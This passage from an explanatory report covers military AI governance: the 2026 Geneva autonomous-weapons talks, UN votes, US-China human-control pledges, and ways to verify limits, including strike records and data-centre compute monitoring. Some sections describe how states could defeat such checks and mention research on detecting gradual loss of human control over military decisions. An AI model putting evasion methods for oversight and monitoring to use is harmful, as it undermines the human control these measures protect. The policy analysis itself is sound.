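| Friday night | Negotiate "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| About 3:30 on Saturday | Replace "negotiate" with "elaborate" and drop "prohibitions and restrictions" |
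| Final decision | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The expert group will do this work in 2027 and 2028. Jurist, citing the draft final document, reports that states will decide only after the drafting whether the result becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the outcome "a significant step forward" in a statement quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). That is partly right, because the old mandate covered only elements of an instrument and the new one is to "elaborate" the instrument itself. But the new mandate doesn't specify what the rules should prohibit, and any party can still prevent their adoption. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear mandate for negotiations.

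### Who blocked a treaty?

Reports of the conference differ on which countries to blame. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises a Guardian account in which diplomats said Russia was deliberately stalling while the Americans looked for a compromise. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* blames Israel as well.

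The accounts are easier to reconcile if we distinguish refusing to negotiate from refusing to be bound. Russia refused both. In September its delegate said that Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that states should choose for themselves how to control these weapons, and that the expert group should remain "a forum for discussions". In November Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" even after supporters of a treaty had dropped their demand for a binding result. Its head of delegation was said to lack instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Russia is therefore the main reason the final text does not mention negotiations.

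Other states besides Russia also stood in the way of a treaty. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. If Russia had given way at 2:00 on Saturday, states would have started negotiations, but still without an agreement to write a treaty. The evidence about Israel is weaker than the evidence about Russia because it comes from other countries' diplomats and press reports.

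China presented itself as more cooperative. The Guardian listed it among the states willing to have a new protocol, and in September its delegate supported developing rules by consensus. But China has long favoured a very narrow ban. In a 2022 paper for the CCW, it described an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, works without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and can learn to exceed what its makers expected. If the ban covered only weapons with all five features, an army could avoid it by fitting an off switch.

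### The veto and the way around it

Under the CCW's consensus rule, a single party can block a proposal. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 1% chance of objecting, a proposal would have about a 28% chance of passing. Large military powers object more readily than small states because they have more to lose and can better withstand the criticism. The rule also gives large powers a reason to take part. Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel all belong to the CCW, and Russia told the September meeting that discussing these weapons in other forums would be counterproductive.

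Supporters could instead write a treaty among themselves, as states have done before. After a CCW conference failed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they signed a ban in December 1997. Another group of states banned cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate such a treaty within 15 months. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or were open to negotiating one.

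A treaty binds only the states that join it. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which border Russia or its ally Belarus, decided in 2025 to leave it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could still restrict what its members build, buy and allow their companies to export. It would put less pressure on the countries most likely to use such weapons in a large war, at least at first. But waiting for those countries to agree has produced no binding rules since 2014.

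The UN General Assembly offers another route, because it decides by vote and includes countries outside the CCW. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on each resolution before the full Assembly does. The Assembly has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023:

| Year | First Committee: for–against–abstaining | Full Assembly: for |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152 |
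| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164 |

In its 2023 resolution, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A United Nations press release lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as voting against it in committee, and China, Israel and Iran among those abstaining. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York open to every state, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. In its 2025 resolution, the Assembly called on CCW parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The vote was 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The First Committee backed another resolution in 2026, with 163 votes in favour according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous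 weapons*.

Small changes in these totals mean little, because some delegations miss a vote. In 2024, five states that had not voted yes in committee did so in the full Assembly, raising the total from 161 to 166, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The larger difference is between the roughly 160 governments that vote for these resolutions and the 98 that are at least open to a binding instrument. A government commits itself to very little by voting for more talks, since General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations.

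The United States has become less willing to support even those. In 2024 it voted for a separate resolution on military AI in general, but in 2025 it voted against a similar one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The American delegation said the resolution, which arranged three days of discussions, risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

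### Promises about nuclear weapons

The United States and China have come closest to agreement on nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had said so together. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

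All of these are political statements that create no legal duty to the other side, so a government could change its policy without breaking a treaty. The brief American and Chinese statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not mention the software that might warn a president that an attack had begun. The commitment by the United States, Britain and France was broader, covering human involvement in the actions that inform a decision as well as those that carry it out.

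Congress has since written part of the idea into American policy. A defence law passed in December 2024 states that the use of AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. A president cannot simply withdraw a law the way they could withdraw a summit statement.

Yet none of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty supported the General Assembly's December 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. The United States, Britain, France and China were apparently willing to promise human control in their own words, but not to let the Assembly define the problem. A no vote shows that the promises rest on each government's own interpretation, but it does not show that a government plans to automate its weapons.

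Presidents Trump and Xi have since extended the subject beyond nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Geneva conference. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence", or SI.

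AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described the agreement in several ways in the same interview. He said that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. The first version could rule out a drone that selects its own target, while the last would allow a general to approve an invasion and then let drones choose their own targets.

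*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. American delegates in Geneva mentioned the presidents' discussions but remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty. The agreement may still be useful, because officials on each side can now ask the other what it means by human involvement. But Bessent's summary does not amount to a ban on autonomous weapons.

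### New START expires

While governments were making these promises, the last treaty limiting the world's two largest nuclear arsenals was running out. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, and no successor was ready.

New START contained nothing about AI, and it had been weakening for years before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, although it said it would keep to the treaty's limits. In 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for a year after the treaty expired, but Russia and the United States had made no formal agreement to do so by then.

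The loss matters for AI because the treaty gave each side information about the other's forces. Under New START, the two countries exchanged data on their missiles and bombers twice a year, notified each other of many movements and inspected each other's bases. If American planners know how many launchers Russia has, they have less reason to assume the worst about a new one. Without that information, they may rely more on satellites and the software that interprets their images. Russia may fear that the United States is using the same software to prepare a disarming strike.

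Now that the limits have ended, states can also respond to that fear more easily by building more weapons. China, whose arsenal is growing fastest, was never part of New START, so even a renewed treaty would have left out one of the countries most concerned about American AI.

### Voluntary declarations

Some governments have tried to agree on good practice without a treaty. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to test military AI thoroughly, train staff not to trust it too much, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

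The declaration covers more kinds of AI than the Geneva talks, since its principles also apply to decision-support systems. These principles would help prevent failures like those at Minab, where officers trusted a system to catch old records, if commanders took them seriously. But the United States wrote the declaration and still endorsed it when those failures happened. States do not have to report on how they follow it, and nobody is responsible for judging whether they do. The first version, from February 2023, included a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but the version states endorsed that November left it out.

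A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has brought in more countries, though some have not kept up their support. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China both supported a general call to action. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action" that included human control over nuclear weapons.

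The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, endorsed its declaration. The United States and China did not endorse it. The documents became more detailed from one summit to the next, so the fall from about 60 endorsements to 35 suggests that many governments were more willing to support general principles than steps to put them into practice. It does not necessarily mean that they care less about the subject. The American refusal was a bigger change, because the United States had previously led much of this work.

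### Rules within the United States

National rules can apply to weapons that no international agreement covers. The main American rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09 from 2012, which the Biden administration updated in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system much as the Geneva draft does, but it does not ban such weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

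The word "appropriate" can be interpreted broadly. Under the directive, a commander may exercise judgement by deciding where and when to release a weapon and what it may attack, so a person does not have to approve every shot. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before an armed service can use them. Weapons that defend a ship or base under human supervision are exempt, since people may be too slow to stop incoming missiles. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

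These rules are likely to change. In June 2026, according to the Xinhua report on the Geneva talks, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The Pentagon had not published a new version by late September. Some provisions in the 2023 directive, such as human checks on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, resemble those that the American delegation helped remove from the Geneva text. While the United States is rewriting its own rules, it has a reason not to accept the old ones in an international document.

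Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. People still disagree about which weapons count as autonomous, and the definition determines which ones get extra scrutiny. The Pentagon created an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, so the definition will probably affect more programmes.

### When a supplier sets the limits

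AI companies can restrict military use through their contracts. Anthropic tried to do this by seeking assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work.

The courts have disagreed about whether it could do so. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic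 asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government's concern is reasonable up to a point. An army cannot plan around software that its maker might change or withdraw during a war, and voters elect governments, not software companies, to decide how to defend the country. But the government could have avoided that risk by buying from another supplier, and the California court thought it had gone further and punished Anthropic for its views. The dispute makes it more expensive for a company to refuse a use that its own government considers lawful.

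Contracts can restrict uses that the public never hears about, but they protect people only if the supplier knows how the customer is using its model and the customer has no equally good alternative. The Pentagon has alternatives, as its use of Grok in the war with Iran showed. Anthropic's two conditions would not have prevented the strike on Minab. Claude was part of Maven at the time, but Maven was not an autonomous weapon, and officers had approved the target.

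## Can limits on military AI be checked and enforced?

None of the promises governments have made about military AI gives other countries a way to check whether it is being kept. The promises may still be useful, because states have kept some agreements for decades without verification and broken others that were legally binding. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to limit weapons from antiquity to the present to find what the successful ones had in common.

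### What made earlier limits last

A weapon's military value mattered most in whether states accepted limits on it. In 1139 Pope Innocent II forbade the use of crossbows against Christians, but within a few decades European armies were using them widely. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas, but the states that own them keep them because they are uniquely effective. Gas is also useful because it forces the enemy to fight in masks, but most governments have decided that its horror and the risk of retaliation outweigh its usefulness.

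Clear rules also helped, such as "no gas" and the ban on lasers designed to blind people. Early limits on submarines and on bombing cities, which allowed attacks on some targets but not others, collapsed in wartime. Technical wording can also leave gaps. The 1899 Hague declarations banned gas-filled projectiles, so Germany released gas from canisters in the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth therefore recommend defining a new weapon by its purpose, as the laser ban does.

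Complicated rules have lasted better when few countries had to agree, as in the missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. Whether an agreement was legally binding made little difference. Scharre and Lamberth think fear of retaliation in kind mattered far more. Nazi Germany, for example, killed huge numbers of people with gas but never used it against an enemy that could respond with gas.

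These conclusions come from comparing cases, and a weapon's military value is hard to judge independently of whether states gave it up. If they did, historians may decide that it was never very valuable.

By these standards, AI is a poor candidate for a general ban and a better one for some narrow limits. A ban on all military AI would be unclear, much like a promise in the 1890s to fight without industrial technology. Software that ranks targets is very useful to armies and causes no distinctive kind of injury, whereas a machine that hunts people on its own arouses more horror. The number of countries involved also varies. About 40 have armed drones, according to Altmann's *Verification Is Possible* (2024), but only a few can make the most advanced chips. It may also be late for some limits, because a weapon is easier to give up before an army depends on it. In 2022, Scharre and Lamberth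 wrote that nobody knew exactly how armed forces would use AI, but by 2026 the US military was relying on Maven in combat.

Experts disagree about how much the history of nuclear arms control applies to AI. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, describes critics who see that history as a distraction from what is new about AI. Maas, in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, draws three lessons from it that don't depend much on how nuclear weapons work. Norms can slow a weapon's spread once states build them into institutions. Organised communities of experts can help start arms control. Many military AI systems will remain prone to "normal accidents", in which parts of a complicated system interact in ways nobody foresaw. An AI weapon could therefore break an agreement its owner meant to keep, and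 other countries would have to work out whether the breach was accidental or deliberate.

An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recommends similar joint work on AI but thinks it must not take decades.

### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

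Inspectors can count missile launchers and often measure features they cannot see. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts built a detector that could tell the two apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted, which the Soviet Union could not alter with a software change.

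A drone is different because a software update can change what it does without changing how it looks. An inspector might find on Monday that a drone attacks only when a pilot tells it to, and on Tuesday its owner could install an update that lets it choose its own targets. The owner could send the same update to ten thousand other drones within minutes. The inspector could ask to see the software, but this might reveal how the drone recognises a tank, and therefore what sort of paint or netting would hide a tank from it.

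Even full access to an AI model might not be enough to check whether it will stay within agreed limits. A modern model consists largely of numbers learned in training, and engineers cannot tell from these numbers what it will do in every situation. Fujimoto and Benz write that there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that cause catastrophic escalation.

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, explains the problem using research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Cheating is easier to detect when military equipment, such as a missile silo, looks different from civilian equipment. Inspections are also safer when the equipment has only a few uses, because inspectors then learn little about anything else. A fermenter is harder to inspect because it can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of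 trade secrets. Military AI is likewise hard to distinguish from civilian AI, and an inspector who checked how Maven handles targets would learn a great deal about how the United States fights.

Every method of checking also leaves some doubt, and governments must decide how much to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections seemed necessary because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. If there were 100 suspicious tremors in a year and ten were secret tests, inspectors choosing sites at random would have a 27% chance of visiting at least one test with three inspections and a 53% chance with seven. Neither chance is obviously good enough, and Daley points out that the number of inspections each side proposed was a political judgement.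 The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

### Five things an agreement could limit

Since AI has so many uses, an agreement would have to pick something more specific to limit.

| Limit on | Example | What other countries could observe | How a state could cheat | Danger it would reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Interceptors in orbit, radar satellites, small armed drones | Launches, orbits, factories | Disguise satellites or arm civilian drones | A disarming strike, or mass drone attacks |
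| Functions | No AI in nuclear launch decisions | Almost nothing | Keep an officer who simply obeys the software | Nuclear war through machine error |
| Uses | No attacks on people without human judgement | Wreckage, witnesses and any records the attacker shares | Falsify records or approve targets without checking | Unlawful killing |
| Behaviour | Drones stay away from nuclear forces | The drones' movements | Change the software during a crisis | Fear that a strike is about to begin |
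| Inputs | Computing power for training AI | Large data centres, electricity use, chip sales | Hide chips or spread the work across many sites | A race for a decisive lead |

Limits on physical objects avoid the problem of verifying software. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that governments that fear swarms of autonomous drones that attack people could ban all small armed drones, however simple. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile because it was hard to verify which ones carried nuclear warheads. But states then have to give up more than the weapon they fear. Ukraine would be very unlikely to agree, because its defence depends on such drones. Even with a ban, soldiers could quickly turn civilian drones into weapons.

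Limits on interceptors in orbit are more promising. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted missile defences, and each side used its own satellites to check the other's compliance. A similar limit in space would maintain a high F, the loss an attacker expects after striking first. A country could not secretly launch the 100,000 interceptors that Pimpale considered, but it might disguise a few hundred as ordinary satellites. American and Soviet negotiators repeatedly failed to ban anti-satellite weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it.

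A rule against AI in launch decisions would be almost impossible to check from outside. CNAS thinks this matters less than it seems, because most states would sign only if the rule already matched how they wanted to make these decisions. The rule could also do harm by forbidding automatic retaliation, which can make leaders less hasty after a doubtful warning. CNAS also suggests requiring a crew aboard every submarine or aircraft that carries nuclear weapons, which would be somewhat easier to verify. Russia's Poseidon might fall outside such a rule because it is closer to a torpedo than to a submarine that returns to port.

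States can check rules about behaviour without seeing the software, for example by watching whether a drone enters a forbidden area. But a rule to keep away from missile submarines would be impossible to follow unless everyone knew where the submarines were, and they are meant to stay hidden. States would have to draw the forbidden areas on a map, around naval bases or the waters where submarines patrol. A state could change its drones' orders during a crisis, but the other side might see them coming and have some warning. It could also mistake a navigation error for the start of an attack.

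Limits on computing power would affect the race for advanced AI much more than they would affect today's weapons. A drone's guidance software can run on a cheap module, and limits on new training would not stop an army's existing models from working.

### Reviewing strikes afterwards

Inspectors might not need to examine a weapon in advance if they could later prove how a state had used it. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) start from the concern that a state that breaks an agreement may gain an advantage over one that keeps it. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they argue that the prospect of proof after the fact should be enough to deter states from using autonomous weapons. They would also inspect the places where armed forces develop, store and use similar weapons, and would rely on national intelligence agencies to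 discover any large violation.

Altmann has more recently proposed secure records as evidence that a person controlled each attack. A drone's control station could, for example, save the video the operator saw, the operator's commands and the time of each. The station would then calculate a hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file, and immediately send the hash to an international organisation. The army would keep the recording secret unless another country complained about a strike. It would then show the recording to inspectors, who would check that it still produced the same hash. The army would reveal one recording instead of all its software, and it could not secretly edit the recording after the complaint.

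A state could still create a false record, for instance by letting software make the decision and logging it under an officer's name. A tamper-resistant recorder would make this harder, but both sides would have to trust the recorder. Even a genuine record shows only that someone approved the attack, so an officer who spent only seconds on each of Lavender's names could have passed a check of the records.

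Records could still help a country investigate its own mistakes, and its army would not need a treaty to keep them. After the strike on the school in Minab, records could have shown who reviewed the target, how long the review took and which satellite images the reviewer opened.

GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, argues that legal reviews before deployment are meaningless for machine-learning systems that change unpredictably in use. This is a serious problem for a weapon that keeps learning in the field. But an army can also freeze the software before issuing it, and the record should then show which version the weapon was running.

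### Monitoring data centres

Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of advanced chips, often for months, so it is easier to detect than a software update. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, assumes that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are. It would move nearly all AI chips to monitored sites. The draft cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent, because states declared 97 production facilities under it and have verifiably destroyed most of them. A data centre would be harder to deal with because it would have to keep serving civilian customers.

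According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to check both that a country used its known chips as it claims and that it has no large hidden supply of chips.

To check the known chips, inspectors could ask a company for saved stages of a training run and repeat randomly chosen parts of the run on computers that both countries trust. If the company had falsified 5% of the parts, 50 random checks would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one. Power meters could show whether the chips had also done other work. If the declared training accounted for 60 days of computing but the meters recorded enough power use for 90, the company would have to explain the other 30.

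Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They consider the six largely independent, so one can catch what another misses. Their claim of independence is less convincing for whistleblowers and interviews, since an engineer too loyal to report a secret project may also be willing to lie about it in an interview.

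The human methods are the closest to ready because they need little new technology and have been part of other agreements. Some chips already have useful features, such as secure boot, which checks that a computer starts only with approved software. But as of July 2025, many of the other tools did not exist or had not been seriously tested. Baker and colleagues expected that states could probably get around the technical checks until researchers made substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets a high standard for these checks by assuming that a state might spend billions of dollars trying to defeat them.

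Daley's more recent assessment is also cautious. Researchers have demonstrated a way to measure and reduce how much secret information a check reveals, but only on six narrow tasks. No one yet knows whether it would work against a hostile government.

Daley considers a possible agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let each other monitor it. The records could reveal more than either side intended. For example, data on power use and equipment failures might show how quickly a country could expand its military computing. Each government would therefore want to share less, which would leave more doubt about cheating. Opponents of the agreement could use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which would increase the fear of spying. Better AI could worsen the problem by extracting more secrets from the same records.

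A fixed limit on computing power would also become outdated. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, after three years a company could reach that ability with a training run one-eighth as large, which it might not have to declare. Models can also become more capable without new training, by spending more time on each answer. Inspectors would have to work quickly, because discovering a secret run after the company had finished and copied the model would be too late.

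Such an agreement is most likely if neither country expects a small lead to last, because both would then gain from advance warning of what the other was doing. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to accept monitoring.

Fujimoto and Benz, of an American national laboratory, argued at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026 that AI researchers should help solve these problems. They propose monitoring computing power only in military AI, to avoid burdening civilian companies. They suspect that computing power is more closely related to danger in military systems than in AI generally, and want researchers to test this.

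Both ideas are open to doubt. The same Claude models can summarise intelligence for Maven and answer a student's questions, so inspectors could not tell from the training alone whether a model was military. A drone that chooses its own targets may also need far less computing power than a model that plans supplies.

Their research agenda also covers safeguards that are hard to remove from a model, ways for rivals' AI systems to cooperate, and methods for detecting when people are gradually losing control of military decisions. All of these are still research proposals. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that decades of negotiation have failed to produce an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, and expect military AI to be even harder to verify. They still think the work is urgent because armed forces are adopting AI without waiting for it.

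### Rules for chance encounters

Confidence-building measures require less of states than limits on weapons do. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 after years of dangerous encounters between their navies. It restricted risky manoeuvres and harassment, set up ways for ships to communicate, and provided for regular meetings to discuss problems.

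In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement based on it. States would share information about autonomous systems they deployed near one another, so that an accident would be less likely to look like an attack. According to CNAS, states could agree on how close an uncrewed ship may come to a crewed one, notify each other before sending autonomous systems into disputed areas, and set up a hotline for incidents. They could also keep such systems out of particularly dangerous places, such as demilitarised zones.

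One possible rule is that an autonomous ship may fire only if someone fires at it first. If every country followed this rule, an autonomous ship would start a fight only by error, such as when its software mistook a flare for a shot. If each ship had a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an error per encounter, the chance of at least one accidental attack in 1,000 encounters between two ships would be about 18%. The other ship would then return fire automatically. A hotline could let the first government explain the accident before the other prepared for war. None of the models in Payne's simulated crises did this.

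CNAS also considers marking autonomous systems with lights, paint or radio signals. Fighter pilots already do something similar when they tilt a wing to show an opponent their missiles. But an opponent can't see autonomy the way they can see a missile, so a navy could put a false marking on a ship. Many systems also switch between human and automatic control, which a simple marking might not show.

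Such agreements have had modest results. Horowitz thinks the Incidents at Sea Agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly, and expects a version for autonomous systems to work best in peacetime. The United States and China signed agreements on military encounters in 1998 and 2014, but dangerous incidents have continued. Agreements between India and China did not prevent deadly fighting on their border in 2020, but both sides mostly kept their promise not to use firearms, which CNAS thinks probably saved lives.

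States could also share methods for testing military AI, which would make accidents less likely. However, better tests might help a rival build more effective weapons. Horowitz would prefer to share something like the coded locks on nuclear weapons, which prevent unauthorised use without making the weapons more powerful. It is still unclear how to build an equivalent for AI.

### Do unverified promises help?

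Critics argue that a promise nobody can check restrains only states that would have behaved well anyway. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a huge programme to make the weapons it banned. CNAS warns that democracies may be at a disadvantage because they are more likely to keep the agreements they sign. GIGA calls the existing voluntary measures on autonomous weapons "clearly insufficient" and wants binding treaties.

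But some agreements without inspectors have worked fairly well. Most states have kept to the 1925 ban on using poison gas in war. The Australia Group has restricted exports of materials for chemical and biological weapons since 1985, though it is informal and not legally binding. A public promise also helps officials who want more testing or oversight, since they can point out that their government has already agreed to it. And one agreement can lead to another. Scharre and Lamberth think the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines probably made the 2008 ban on cluster munitions possible.

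Whether a state keeps a promise that others can't verify depends largely on what it could gain by breaking it. A government that wants people to control its nuclear weapons gains little by secretly giving that control to a machine. An army whose drones keep losing contact with their pilots could gain a great deal by letting the drones choose targets, so a ban on this would be much harder to maintain in a long war.

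Fear of retaliation could also help enforce limits on military AI. If one army began using forbidden software, its enemy might do the same within weeks, so the first army would gain only a brief advantage. Fast software updates make cheating easier, but they also allow faster retaliation. A desperate government might still decide that a brief advantage was worth the retaliation.

Retaliation in kind would be a much weaker deterrent if a country could gain a lasting lead by secretly training a far more capable model. Daley suggests that states agree on penalties in advance, such as stricter inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets. These penalties would have to begin before the training finished, so such an agreement would depend heavily on monitoring technology that engineers have barely begun to test.
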